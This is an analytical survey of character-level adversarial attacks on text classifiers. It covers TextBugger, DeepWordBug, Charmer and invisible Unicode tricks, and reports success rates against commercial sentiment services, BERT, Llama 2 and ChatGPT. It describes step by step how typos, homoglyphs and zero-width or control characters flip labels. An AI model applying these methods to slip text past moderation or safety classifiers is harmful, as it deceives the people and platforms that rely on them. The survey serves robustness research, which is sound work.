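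The gradient does much worse than the scores, which is surprising because an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. But their baseline uses only the size of the gradient to choose a position, whereas HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the replacement. The result is therefore weak evidence against white-box attacks in general.

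Thirty edits can misspell about 36% of the words in an average Amazon review (83 words) and 23% in an average Yelp review (130 words). In an example from the same paper's spam test, "texas gas system to the carthage curve" became "texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". Gao and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered texts. They rely on the research on reading jumbled words, which is weak evidence that people can understand a text with a third of its words misspelt.

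The attack also worked better on negative texts, where accuracy fell to 20%, than on positive ones, where it fell only to 60%. One possible reason is that an unknown word can be evidence for a label. In the spam collection, 70% of the unknown words were in spam, so misspelling a word there adds a hint of spam. If unknown words are more common in positive reviews, misspelling "awful" removes a negative word and adds a mildly positive one.

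### How TextBugger chooses a sentence, a word and a typo

DeepWordBug needs at least one query for every word in the text. TextBugger saves most of them by looking for the important sentences first:

1. Submit each sentence of the review separately. Discard those with a different label from the whole review, and sort the rest by confidence.
2. In the top sentence, delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the confidence falls.
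3. Make five altered versions of the top word, submit the text with each, and keep the version that lowers the confidence most.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move on to the next word and, when the sentence runs out, to the next sentence.

The five versions are:

- a space inside the word, as in "wea k", for words of up to five letters;
- a deleted letter, as in "literaly", but never the first or last;
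- a swap of two neighbouring inner letters, as in "fooilsh";
- a look-alike character, as in "terrib1e", or a neighbouring key;
- a near-synonym, such as "silly" for "foolish", from the five closest words in a set of word vectors.

Trying all five kinds of edit matters because the attacker doesn't know how a service processes text. The service might correct spelling or split unfamiliar words into pieces. Li and colleagues found that inserting a space most often worked best against Microsoft and Amazon, and substituting a character most often worked best against IBM. Replacing a word with a near-synonym seldom worked best.

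As a rough estimate, for a film review of 216 words in ten sentences, with three edits in the top-ranked sentence, TextBugger needs 48 queries: one for the whole review, ten for the sentences, about 22 for the words in the top-ranked sentence and 15 for the candidate edits. DeepWordBug with Replace-1 needs 217 just to rank the words. The next section compares both attacks with Charmer, which, unlike them, is designed to find the fewest possible edits.

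The TextAttack library's version of TextBugger ranks words directly, so results reported under the name "TextBugger" don't always come from exactly the same procedure.

### Ten sentiment systems under attack

Li and colleagues tested nine online services and fastText, a model Facebook had released for anyone to run. These are the results on IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words. The last column gives the success rate on MR, a collection of much shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

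| System | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger | Seconds per text, TextBugger | TextBugger success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33.5 | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99.3 | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 23.0 | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 4.6 | 95.7% |
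| fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 0.03 | 65.5% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 129.0 | 91.7% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 134.0 | 90.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 45.0 | 94.1% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 59.4 | 87.0% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 117.1 | 94.8% |

On IMDB, TextBugger changed the label from Amazon's service by editing 1.2% of the words, or about two or three words per review. In one example, three edits were enough: "wea k", "Unf0rtunately" and "terrib1e". DeepWordBug changed a fixed 10% of the words and still had a lower success rate against every system.

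Li and colleagues report how many seconds each attack took instead of how many queries it made. DeepWordBug took five to fifteen times as long as TextBugger on the nine online services, roughly as expected from the difference in queries. But the times also depend on how fast each service answers, so the 134 seconds for TheySay doesn't mean it was harder to fool than Amazon.

The results on the services are about as good as those obtained with full access to a model. Li and colleagues ran a white-box version of TextBugger against three models they had trained. It flipped 87% to 95% of the correct labels on IMDB and 80% to 93% on MR. Changing a random 10% of the words flipped less than 3%.

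An attacker with a limited number of queries can prepare a text on another model and submit only the finished version to the commercial service. Li and colleagues took texts that had fooled their own models and sent them to Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Between 14.5% and 39.5% fooled these services too, a far lower success rate than that of the direct attack.

### Did the reviews keep their meaning?

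TextBugger stops altering a review if the text becomes too different from the original. To measure similarity, Li and colleagues turned both texts into vectors with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and computed the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They set the minimum at 0.8. In the white-box tests on IMDB, almost 90% of the altered reviews scored at least 0.9, and the average in the tests against Amazon's service was 0.97.

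These scores don't establish that the edited reviews keep their original sentiment. Changing any three words in a 216-word review will barely move the vector. The encoder also measures general similarity of meaning, so it can give a high score to two texts on the same subject with different polarity.

The human study is better evidence, and it suggests that the edits rarely changed what readers understood. Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 online workers and collected about three answers per text. The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and found 30.1% of the attack's edits and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were easiest to spot, and workers noticed "0" for "o" much more often than "1" for "l". The texts included toxic comments as well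 as film reviews, so the figures are not for sentiment alone.

### How old the service results are

The figures for the ten systems are historical. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. There appears to be no published retest of these services since 2025. Other attacks on commercial services using zero-width characters, covered in a later section, don't show whether misspellings such as "terrib1e" still fool Amazon's service.

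The nearest recent evidence comes from models that anyone can download. In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) ran TextBugger on seven language models trained to label SST-2 reviews. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded on 60% to 79% of the texts and took an average of 33 to 62 queries per text. The seven models, which include BERT and GPT-2, are all several years old, so these results are weak evidence about the companies' current models.

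### When the service hides its scores

Both attacks depend on confidence scores, so a service could try to defend against them by returning only the label. An attacker would then see no effect from the first misspelling in "Good cast but awful film".

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) detects progress from labels alone. Suppose a negative review consists of four sentences: "The plot is awful. I nearly fell asleep. The music is lovely. The cast is charming." The attacker submits each sentence separately and learns that two are negative and two positive. The attacker then joins the two positive sentences and adds "The plot is awful". If this shorter text is labeled negative, it is probably only just negative. Replacing "awful" with a synonym might then flip the label of the shorter text even if it doesn't flip that of the whole review, and the attacker learns that the synonym helps.

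TextDecepter ranks sentences in the same way. The most important are those that can turn the positive part negative on their own, followed by those that need one other sentence, then two, and so on. The number of combinations can double with each additional sentence. Ranking the words requires no queries, because the attacker orders them by part of speech, trying adjectives before adverbs.

The attacker accepts a synonym if it flips the predicted label of the whole review, the sentence that contains it, or one of the mixed texts, in that order of preference. Once the review's label has flipped, the attacker restores every original word that did not need replacing.

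Against Google's service on MR reviews, TextDecepter cut accuracy from 76.4% to 16.6%, a success rate of 78.3%, with about 127 queries per review. TextBugger reached 86.9% with access to scores, and DeepWordBug reached 67.3%. Access to scores is not the only difference, because TextDecepter replaces words and never misspells them. TextDecepter also changed 10% to 12% of the words, compared with 3.8% for TextBugger, although the two papers may count words differently. Li and colleagues report an average of 32 words per MR review, while Saxena reports 20, a length at which changing a single word already changes 5% of the review.

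Long reviews take many more queries to attack. On IMDB, Saxena cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 88.3% to 30.9% with an average of 1,720 queries. When the attack accepted only synonyms that flipped the classification of the whole review, accuracy fell only to 63.2%, so the signal from the shorter texts accounts for much of the attack's success.

By comparison, *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025) reports a success rate of 99.70% with an average of 27.49 queries for an attack that uses scores. The attacker first builds a dictionary of useful word substitutions from earlier data. The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but hiding scores seems to slow attacks without preventing them. A platform may also notice 1,700 near-copies of one review more easily than 27.

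In one of TextDecepter's examples, replacing "beautiful" with "resplendent" in "strange and beautiful film" made Google's service change its label from positive to negative. In a human check of 100 altered MR reviews, people's labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% or 93% of cases, depending on how strictly the attack matched the grammar of the replaced word. Some replacements are clumsy, though, such as "miserly popcorn comedy" for "cheap popcorn comedy".

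### Keeping the explanation unchanged

Some systems show an explanation with the label, typically by highlighting the words that contributed most to it. A person who doubts the label can check whether those words make sense. Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed an attack, AdvChar, that changes the label but leaves the explanation largely unchanged.

The explanation also gives the attacker the ranking of words that DeepWordBug and TextBugger have to compute from confidence scores. AdvChar replaces one character in the highest-ranked word with a similar-looking one and submits the text again. If the label hasn't flipped, it keeps the edit and moves to the next word. The attack fails if the words' order of importance changes by more than a set limit. Hiding the scores therefore gives little protection if the service displays an explanation.

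Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested three common explanation methods, SHAP, saliency maps and LIME, with each of the seven models. These are the averages over the models on SST-2:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvChar with SHAP | 64.7% | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| AdvChar with saliency maps | 73.4% | 60.9 | 2.1 |
| AdvChar with LIME | 69.6% | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| TextBugger | 68.9% | 38.1 | 9.0 |

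The AdvChar paper says its attack consistently outperforms TextBugger, but on SST-2 the success rates are about the same, and with SHAP AdvChar does worse on five of the seven models. Its real advantage is that it changes about two characters instead of nine. The query counts may also make AdvChar look more efficient than it is. LIME builds an explanation by running the classifier on many altered copies of a text, and an average of 18 queries can hardly include those runs.

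To compare explanations before and after an attack, they used intersection over union, which divides what two explanations have in common by everything that appears in either. A score of 1 means the explanations are identical. On SST-2, AdvChar scored between 0.57 and 0.77, and TextBugger between 0.28 and 0.36. TextBugger's low scores are expected because it doesn't try to preserve the explanation.

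It is less clear that a preserved explanation would deceive anyone. If the system labels a negative review "positive" but still highlights a misspelt "awful" as the main reason, an attentive reader has good grounds for suspicion. Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared the highlighted texts by eye and found them very similar, but didn't test whether people trusted the result when they saw the label and explanation together.

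## Finding the fewest edits: Charmer on BERT and on large language models

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words of a review to reduce the number of queries, but they often change more characters than they need to. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack designed to flip a label with as few character edits as possible, though it needs many more queries. On the 872 development sentences of SST-2, Charmer flipped every label that BERT had got right, with an average of 1.47 edits per sentence.

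### Three kinds of edit in one operation

Charmer searches the set of all texts within k edits of the original text S:

$$\mathcal{S}_k(S, \Gamma) = \{S' : d_{lev}(S, S') \leq k\}$$

Γ is the alphabet, the set of characters that the attacker may use, and d_lev is the edit distance. A classifier is k-robust at S if it gives the same label as S to every text that the attacker can reach from S in at most k edits. An attack succeeds if it finds one such text with a different label.

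To list the texts one edit away, Charmer puts an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "·H·e·l·l·o·", with eleven positions. It then writes one symbol into one position and removes the slots that are still empty. The symbol can be any character in the alphabet or the empty mark itself:

- writing "a" over the "e" replaces a letter and gives "Hallo";
- writing "o" into the last slot inserts a letter and gives "Helloo";
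- writing the empty mark over an "l" deletes it and gives "Helo".

Every edit is now a choice of one position and one symbol, which makes the candidates easy to count. A text of |S| characters has 2|S| + 1 positions, and there are |Γ| + 1 symbols. Each edit can also make the text one character longer, so the number of texts within k edits is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}_k(S, \Gamma)| \leq (|\Gamma| + 1)^k \, (2(|S| + k) - 1)^k$$

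The film review from the first section has 60 characters, and a standard English keyboard can type 95. One edit therefore gives at most 96 × 121 = 11,616 candidates, about ten times as many as Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow. Two edits give at most 96² × 123², or about 139 million. At a thousand texts per second, a full search would take 12 seconds for one edit and 39 hours for two.

The bound counts some texts more than once. For example, deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo". The review has only about 11,400 distinct one-edit versions.

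### The search

Charmer measures progress by the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label y:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(S'), y) = \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} f(S')_{\hat{y}} - f(S')_y$$

The label flips when the margin rises above zero. In the first section's example, scores of 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative give a margin of −3.0, and the edited review's scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give a margin of 0.7. Raw scores can still change when a classifier is so confident that HotFlip's loss is almost flat.

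Most positions in a text hardly matter, so Charmer tests positions before it tries characters. It writes a space into each position in turn, or the empty mark if the position already holds a space, and records the margin. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest margins.

Suppose a classifier labels the one-word review "fun" positive with a margin of −2.0, and the attacker keeps only two positions. The margins in this table are invented.

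| Position | Text after the test | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slot) | " fun" | −2.0 |
| 2 (f) | " un" | −0.4 |
| 3 (slot) | "f un" | −0.9 |
| 4 (u) | "f n" | −0.6 |
| 5 (slot) | "fu n" | −1.1 |
| 6 (n) | "fu " | −1.0 |
| 7 (slot) | "fun " | −2.0 |

The attacker keeps positions 2 and 4 and tries every symbol in both. With an alphabet of 55 characters, that makes 2 × 56 = 112 candidates. If "fxn" has the highest margin, 0.3, the label has flipped and the attack stops. It has run the classifier 7 + 112 = 119 times, instead of the 392 needed to try every symbol in every position.

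If the best candidate still has a negative margin, Charmer keeps that edit, tests all the positions again on the edited text and adds another, up to ten edits. DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank only once, so they miss any change in importance that an edit causes.

For the 60-character review and the full keyboard, Charmer needs about 4,100 runs to choose two edits. It can miss two edits that work only together, so its average edit counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed. A quicker version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the best position in each round.

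### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited the alphabet to characters that occur in the dataset, of which SST-2 has 55. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text. The table compares Charmer with other attacks on the same sentences. TextFooler, TextGrad and BERT-Attack replace whole words, TextBugger replaces words and changes characters, and the others only change characters.

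| Attack | BERT: success | Edits | Similarity | Seconds | RoBERTa: success | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100.0% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 99.5% | 1.76 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100.0% | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 99.4% | 2.29 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.9% | 2.22 | 0.85 | 4.86 | 92.9% | 2.52 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.74 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 84.3% | 4.61 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.9% | 8.55 | 0.53 | 33.81 | 49.8% | 8.88 |
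| TextBugger | 68.5% | 5.97 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 61.1% | 6.85 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 95.0% | 17.76 |
| TextGrad | 94.0% | 21.61 | 0.75 | 19.94 | 95.5% | 17.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 12.19 | 0.87 | 239.80 | 64.2% | 11.26 |

Edit distance makes the word-level attacks look worse than they are, since replacing a word usually takes several character edits. Similarity, the cosine score from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, is a fairer comparison, and Charmer's lead over TextFooler is smaller on that measure. TextBugger scores slightly higher than Charmer on BERT, probably because it stops attacking a review when the similarity falls too low.

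A single edit was enough to change BERT's label for 64% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. By calculation, the other 36% needed about 2.3 edits on average.

Part of Charmer's advantage comes from looser rules. Pruthi and colleagues' attack doesn't change short words or the first and last letters of longer ones, while Charmer can change any character and most often inserts punctuation marks and symbols. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer under nearly the same rules as Pruthi and colleagues' attack, it still flipped 96.7% of BERT's correct labels with an average of 1.86 edits. The better search therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in success rate, and the looser rules account for the rest. The rules matter much more when a spelling corrector protects the classifier, as a later section describes.

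The average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, so each edit takes about 214 + 20 × 56, or 1,334, runs of the classifier. A successful attack takes about 2,000. An attacker with a copy of the model and a fast graphics processor can do this easily, because the processor runs many candidates at once. To attack a commercial service, they would have to send it about 2,000 near-copies of the same sentence, while DeepWordBug needs about twenty queries for a sentence of that length.

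Texts that fool one model often fail to fool another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this, the success rate never exceeded 55.5% for any pair of models or any task, and on news topics it stayed below 10%. The attack stops at the first edit that pushes the margin above zero, so the text only barely fools the first model and may not fool a different one.

These results are for single sentences of about 100 characters. Longer texts seem to need more edits. On news items of up to 844 characters, Charmer needed 3.68 edits on average to change the topic label. The experiments did not include full-length film or product reviews, which contain more evidence of the writer's opinion.

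### Whether the opinion survives

These are three of Charmer's successful attacks on BERT:

| Original | Edited | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's a charming and often affecting journey | it's a %harming and often affecting journey | positive | negative |
| unflinchingly bleak and desperate | unflinchingly ableak and desperate | negative | positive |
| … hope that nolan is poised to embark … | … hope that no$an is poised to embark … | positive | negative |

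The second and third edits look harmless. The first is less clearly so, because the typo leaves the word "harming" after the percent sign, but the rest of the sentence still reads as praise.

TextGrad changed the first sentence to "it's a dangerous and often affecting travelling", and BAE, another word-level attack, changed the second to "unflinchingly happy and desperate". TextGrad's developers found that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, a figure Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite.

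Charmer has no rule against edits that change a sentence's meaning. HotFlip rejects any edit that produces a real word, but Charmer would accept a change from "not worth seeing" to "now worth seeing". In one attack on a different task, it turned "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation. Some of the flipped labels in SST-2 could therefore be correct for the edited text. It is hard to tell how many because Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity by computer and did not ask people to label the edited sentences.

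Automatic scores are a poor substitute for such a check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show this for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. With GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter based on perplexity would accept the sentence with the opposite opinion and reject the one with the typo.

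### Why some words matter more

The sentence about the charming journey also appears in the BERT study by Sun and colleagues. They changed "it's" to "ut's", and the label stayed positive. Charmer flipped the label with one edit to the word "charming".

A typo that breaks up a word removes most of the evidence that the word gave BERT. Losing "it" has almost no effect, because the word appears in both positive and negative reviews, but losing "charming" leaves only "affecting" as a sign of praise. Sun and colleagues estimated how much evidence each word provides from the size of the gradient at that word.

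Readers may notice the harmless typo more easily. In the three-second reading test from the first section, people spotted more of the sentences with typos when the typos were in the words that mattered least to BERT. Sun and colleagues suggest that these are often common words like "the" and "it", which readers know so well that a wrong letter stands out.

A word can be informative to a classifier without expressing an opinion. In Charmer's third example, changing one letter of "Nolan", a director's name, flipped the label.

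Sun and colleagues and Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested BERT on the same 872 sentences, so their results show how much depends on the choice of edit:

| Attack | Share of BERT's correct labels that flip |
|---|---|
| One typo in the word with the smallest gradient | 1% |
| One typo in a random word | 7% |
| One typo in the word with the largest gradient | 26% |
| One edit that Charmer chooses | 64% |
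| Up to ten edits that Charmer chooses | 100% |

The first three rows come from a separately trained classifier whose clean accuracy is 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for the last two rows. That difference is far too small to explain the pattern.

The gradient is useful for the first typo but much less useful for later ones. Accuracy was still 57.5% after three typos and stopped falling at 53.0% after seven, because the method kept editing words that already contained typos. Sun and colleagues recommend that an attacker target a mix of informative and random words. Charmer avoids the problem by measuring the effect of a change at every position after each edit.

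### Asking a language model for the label

Many people now get a sentiment label by giving a large language model a prompt that contains the review. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, rather than a separate score for each label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a prompt that asks whether the review is positive or negative and ends with "The answer is", then compared the probabilities of the two label words. If "positive" has a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.20, the margin for a positive review is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. The attack changes only the review within the prompt.

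They tested two seven-billion-parameter chat models from 2023, Llama 2-Chat from Meta and Vicuna, which an academic team built from Meta's earlier Llama. Such models are slow to run, so they used only Charmer-Fast and added a shortcut. It hides each token in turn to find the ten that matter most, then tests up to 40 positions inside those tokens. On Llama 2, the shortcut cut the time per sentence from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds and barely changed the success rate.

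| Attack on SST-2 | BERT: success | Llama 2: success | Edits | Vicuna: success | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-Fast | 100.0% | 95.5% | 2.55 | 91.9% | 2.47 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 85.8% | 20.91 | – | – |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 50.8% | 5.24 | 30.7% | 4.22 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 41.9% | 8.99 | 23.0% | 9.97 |

The table omits TextFooler's result on Vicuna because all four published figures for it are identical to those for Llama 2 on another task, which looks like a copying error.

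Vicuna and BERT are almost equally robust under Charmer-Fast, although both large language models take more edits than BERT's 1.74. Vicuna would seem far more robust than BERT if judged by DeepWordBug alone, because the older attacks mostly failed to find edits that exist.

The attack depends on the model's probabilities, so someone who sees only the word "positive" in a chat window is in the same position as the attacker in the previous section whose service hides its scores. The experiments also used only one prompt per model, so it isn't clear whether an edited review would still fool the same model if the question were worded differently.

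### One typo at a time: ChatGPT

Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT without access to its scores. They asked it to label product reviews from Amazon and film review sentences from SST as positive, negative or neutral, then changed one word in each text and asked again. They made four kinds of change:

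- a typo, such as "shoAt" for "short";
- a homoglyph change, which replaces the letters of a word with look-alikes;
- a homophone, such as "ore" for "or";
- a synonym, such as "cloth" for "fabric".

| Change to one word | Accuracy on Amazon reviews | Accuracy on SST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.7% |
| Homophone | 84.5% | 74.2% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |

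Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a sentiment system based on ChatGPT can be robust in practice, with some weakness against synonyms. That conclusion is generous, given that the system's score fell from 80.7% to 38.7%. Even one typo lowered the score by 13 to 19 points.

These figures call for caution because some don't fit the stated sample sizes. The study gives the SST sample as 1,101 texts, but 61.3%, 74.2% and 38.7% can't be shares of 1,101 at the four decimal places it reports. They match 19/31, 23/31 and 12/31 exactly, which suggests that the test used 31 texts or a small multiple of 31. With 31 texts, the whole effect of typos would come from six of them. Several of the Amazon figures don't fit the stated 983 texts either.

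ChatGPT's labels can also change without any edit. Ouyang and colleagues sent the same input from two devices at the same time and received different responses. They also found that the December 2023 version was worse at recognising neutral reviews than the June version. A label that changes after a typo might therefore have changed anyway. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to submit the unedited text several times, but the study reports no such baseline.

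A changed label is not always a mistake. One successful attack altered the look of a word in "one long string of cliches", and ChatGPT's answer changed from neutral to negative, which is probably how most readers would label the sentence.

The typo results don't show that ChatGPT was more robust than Llama 2, even though they look much milder than Charmer's 95.5% on Llama 2. The typo test changed one word without searching for the most harmful change. On BERT, one typo in a random word flipped 7% of the correct labels, while a full search flipped all of them. ChatGPT could have a similar gap that a one-typo test can't detect.

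### Typo tests on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have much the same limitation and cover tasks other than sentiment. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models that anyone can download work out what a user wants from a short request. The tests add random typos to 500 requests. Among the 28 models that did the task reasonably well, typos hurt performance more than lower-case text, missing punctuation or swapped words did.

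Accuracy on clean text did not predict robustness. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by almost nine times as many points as they did for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. A company that chooses a sentiment model by its clean accuracy could end up with one that is vulnerable to typos.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) finds that typos harm classification less than reasoning. When typos affected 10% of the text, Qwen models were almost as good at judging whether one sentence follows from another as they were without typos. On maths problems, accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest noise level, 70%. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones, but typos lowered their accuracy too.

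Sentiment labelling is closer to the classification task than to the maths, so today's best models probably tolerate random typos in reviews fairly well. But published tests of attacks like Charmer on sentiment labelling by 2026's leading models are hard to find, and it remains unclear whether changing two or three characters would still be enough to flip a label.

### The same characters, cut differently

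A typo changes a word's letters and usually also how the tokeniser splits it. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, kept the text the same and changed only the split. In their example, "revolution" can be one token, four tokens (re, v, ol, ution) or ten single letters. A tokeniser normally picks the same split every time, so the model is trained little or not at all on the others.

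They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on word puzzles, such as which of four words contains the most letters "b". With normal cuts, it answered 94.0% of the puzzles correctly. Random cuts lowered this by 29.8 percentage points.

They then searched for the worst ways to split the text into tokens, using an earlier method by other researchers. The search starts from the normal tokens and looks at every alternative that introduces two new ones. It keeps the alternative with the largest margin between the best wrong answer and the right one, then repeats from there. This is similar to Charmer's greedy loop, but the edit distance between the original and attacked text is zero. The search reduced accuracy to 6.1%.

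Spelling puzzles probably exaggerate the effect, because their answers depend on the letters inside each token. Steger and colleagues also gave ordinary multiple-choice questions to a Llama model with eight billion parameters, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Random cuts in the question lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 84.6% on questions about cause and effect, and from 52.4% to 45.1% on SocialIQA, a collection of questions about social situations. The study doesn't test sentiment classification. The closest it comes to an emotion label is a SocialIQA question that asks how someone would feel after making breakfast for two tired people.

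Training on randomly cut text removes much of the weakness. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on puzzles with varied cuts, random cuts at test time barely affected its performance, and their best result under the worst-case search was 69.6%. The extra training doesn't make the model slower to use.

They also prove a bound on how far new cuts can move the output of a simplified model with a single layer. The bound grows with the square root of k, the number of token changes:

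$$\gamma = C\sqrt{k}$$

Here C depends on the model's weights. The result limits the worst case, but it doesn't show that any particular label will change.

An attacker needs unusual access to use this method directly, because a service that accepts text does its own tokenising. A person who posts a review can change how it is split into tokens only by changing its characters, though some of those characters can be invisible.

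## Invisible and look-alike characters

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers called code points. Unicode, the standard behind almost all text on the web, assigns a code point to every character, and a font supplies the shape that appears on the screen. The Latin "A" is U+0041 and the Cyrillic "А" is U+0410, but they look alike in most fonts. Some characters have no shape, and others only control the display order of the characters around them. A tokeniser processes the code points rather than the shapes people read.

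Software can read a text differently from a person even without an attacker. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives a short message about love that contains emoji and look-alike letters. A person counts eight words and emoji in total, but three common language-research tools count nine or thirteen.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) turned this gap into an attack in *Bad Characters*. If the edited text looks the same as the original, people have no reason to label it differently, so the claim that the edit preserves the label is much easier to defend than it is for misspellings. Edit distance is a poor measure of such attacks, since one of the invisible changes adds ten characters.

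### Four changes to one sentence

"I hate this album" is an example from Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*. Each change in this table leaves it looking the same on the screen:

| Change | Stored form of "hate" | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width character | ha[zero-width space]te | "ha", an unknown token, "te" |
| Homoglyph | h[Cyrillic а]te | a rare token, or an unknown one |
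| Reordering control | [right to left]etah[end] | "etah" between unknown tokens |
| Deletion control | hax[backspace]te | "hax", an unknown token, "te" |

A zero-width space between two words adds one unknown token and leaves the words whole. An unknown token is the placeholder for anything missing from the tokeniser's list. Inside a word, a zero-width space can also split the word into shorter pieces, much as a typo does.

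If the tokeniser's vocabulary includes a homoglyph, the model instead uses a learned vector for it, which is likely to be poor because few training texts contain that spelling.

Reordering control characters exist so that documents can mix English with right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker can store letters in the wrong order and add these characters so that the text displays correctly. Boucher and colleagues give a method that produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored orders for a string of n characters, or 65,536 for a 17-character string.

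A deletion control, such as a backspace, removes a character from the screen, but the model still processes that character. Boucher and colleagues inserted one character and one backspace at a time. In principle, an attacker could hide a whole word, for example by inserting "love" followed by four backspaces.

The four changes differ in how practical they are. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so a deletion attack usually requires the attacker to send the raw characters directly to the model. Zero-width characters and homoglyphs may appear as boxes if the font lacks them, but *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both survived delivery by SMS and its successor, RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS.

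### Searching without gradients

Boucher and colleagues chose the changes with differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's output. Each candidate is a list of numbers that says where the changes go and which characters they use. The search starts with 32 random candidates. To improve one of them, it picks three others, a, b and c, and replaces some of the candidate's numbers with

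$$a_k + F \, (b_k - c_k)$$

where k marks the place in the list and F sets the size of the step. Suppose a, b and c put a change at characters 3, 12 and 8, and F is 0.5. The new position is 3 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 5, the "t" of "hate". If the new candidate scores at least as well as the old one, it takes its place. When the candidates begin to agree on where to make the changes, the differences shrink and the search concentrates on that area.

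The search in "Bad Characters" runs for at most ten rounds, so attacking one text takes up to about 350 queries: 32 for the first candidates and 320 for their replacements. The paper repeats each experiment with budgets of zero to five changes. The TextAttack library now includes the whole attack, so running it takes little expertise.

### The emotion experiment

*Bad Characters* calls one of its tests sentiment analysis, but the labels are emotions. Boucher and colleagues attacked a DistilBERT model trained on the Emotion dataset, the six-label collection of Twitter messages described in the first section. They tried to push each of 500 messages towards each of the six labels. With five changes, the most effective kind succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Zero-width characters had no effect.

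The 79.2% needs some adjustment. One of the six targets is the label that the classifier already gives, so a sixth of the attempts, or 17%, succeed with no change at all. Boucher and colleagues make the same point about their test on textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and the starting rate is about a third. If the emotion test counts attempts in the same way, the success rate for the other five labels is

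$$\frac{6 \times 0.792 - 1}{5} \approx 0.75$$

This is still a strong result for a targeted attack, and an untargeted one would do at least as well.

Zero-width characters also failed against a toxic-comment classifier and a model that finds names in text. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data contained these characters or that the tokenisers ignore them. The second explanation seems more likely for DistilBERT, because BERT's standard tokeniser discards control characters before it splits the text. This turns "ha[zero-width space]te" back into "hate", but it leaves the reordered word as "etah" and the word with a deleted letter as "haxte", because the control characters that made them display as "hate" are gone.

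Hiding the scores would probably not help much. In the entailment test, attacks with five changes succeeded in 80.0% of attempts when the attacker saw the probabilities and in 79.6% with only the label. TextDecepter, the attack on Google's service described earlier, needed elaborate tricks to make progress without scores, but differential evolution submits hundreds of varied texts with or without scores, and one of them may work.

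With ten changes, the invisible-character attacks were about as effective on entailment as TextBugger and DeepWordBug. An attacker can keep adding invisible characters without making the text harder to read, whereas adding misspellings eventually makes it unreadable.

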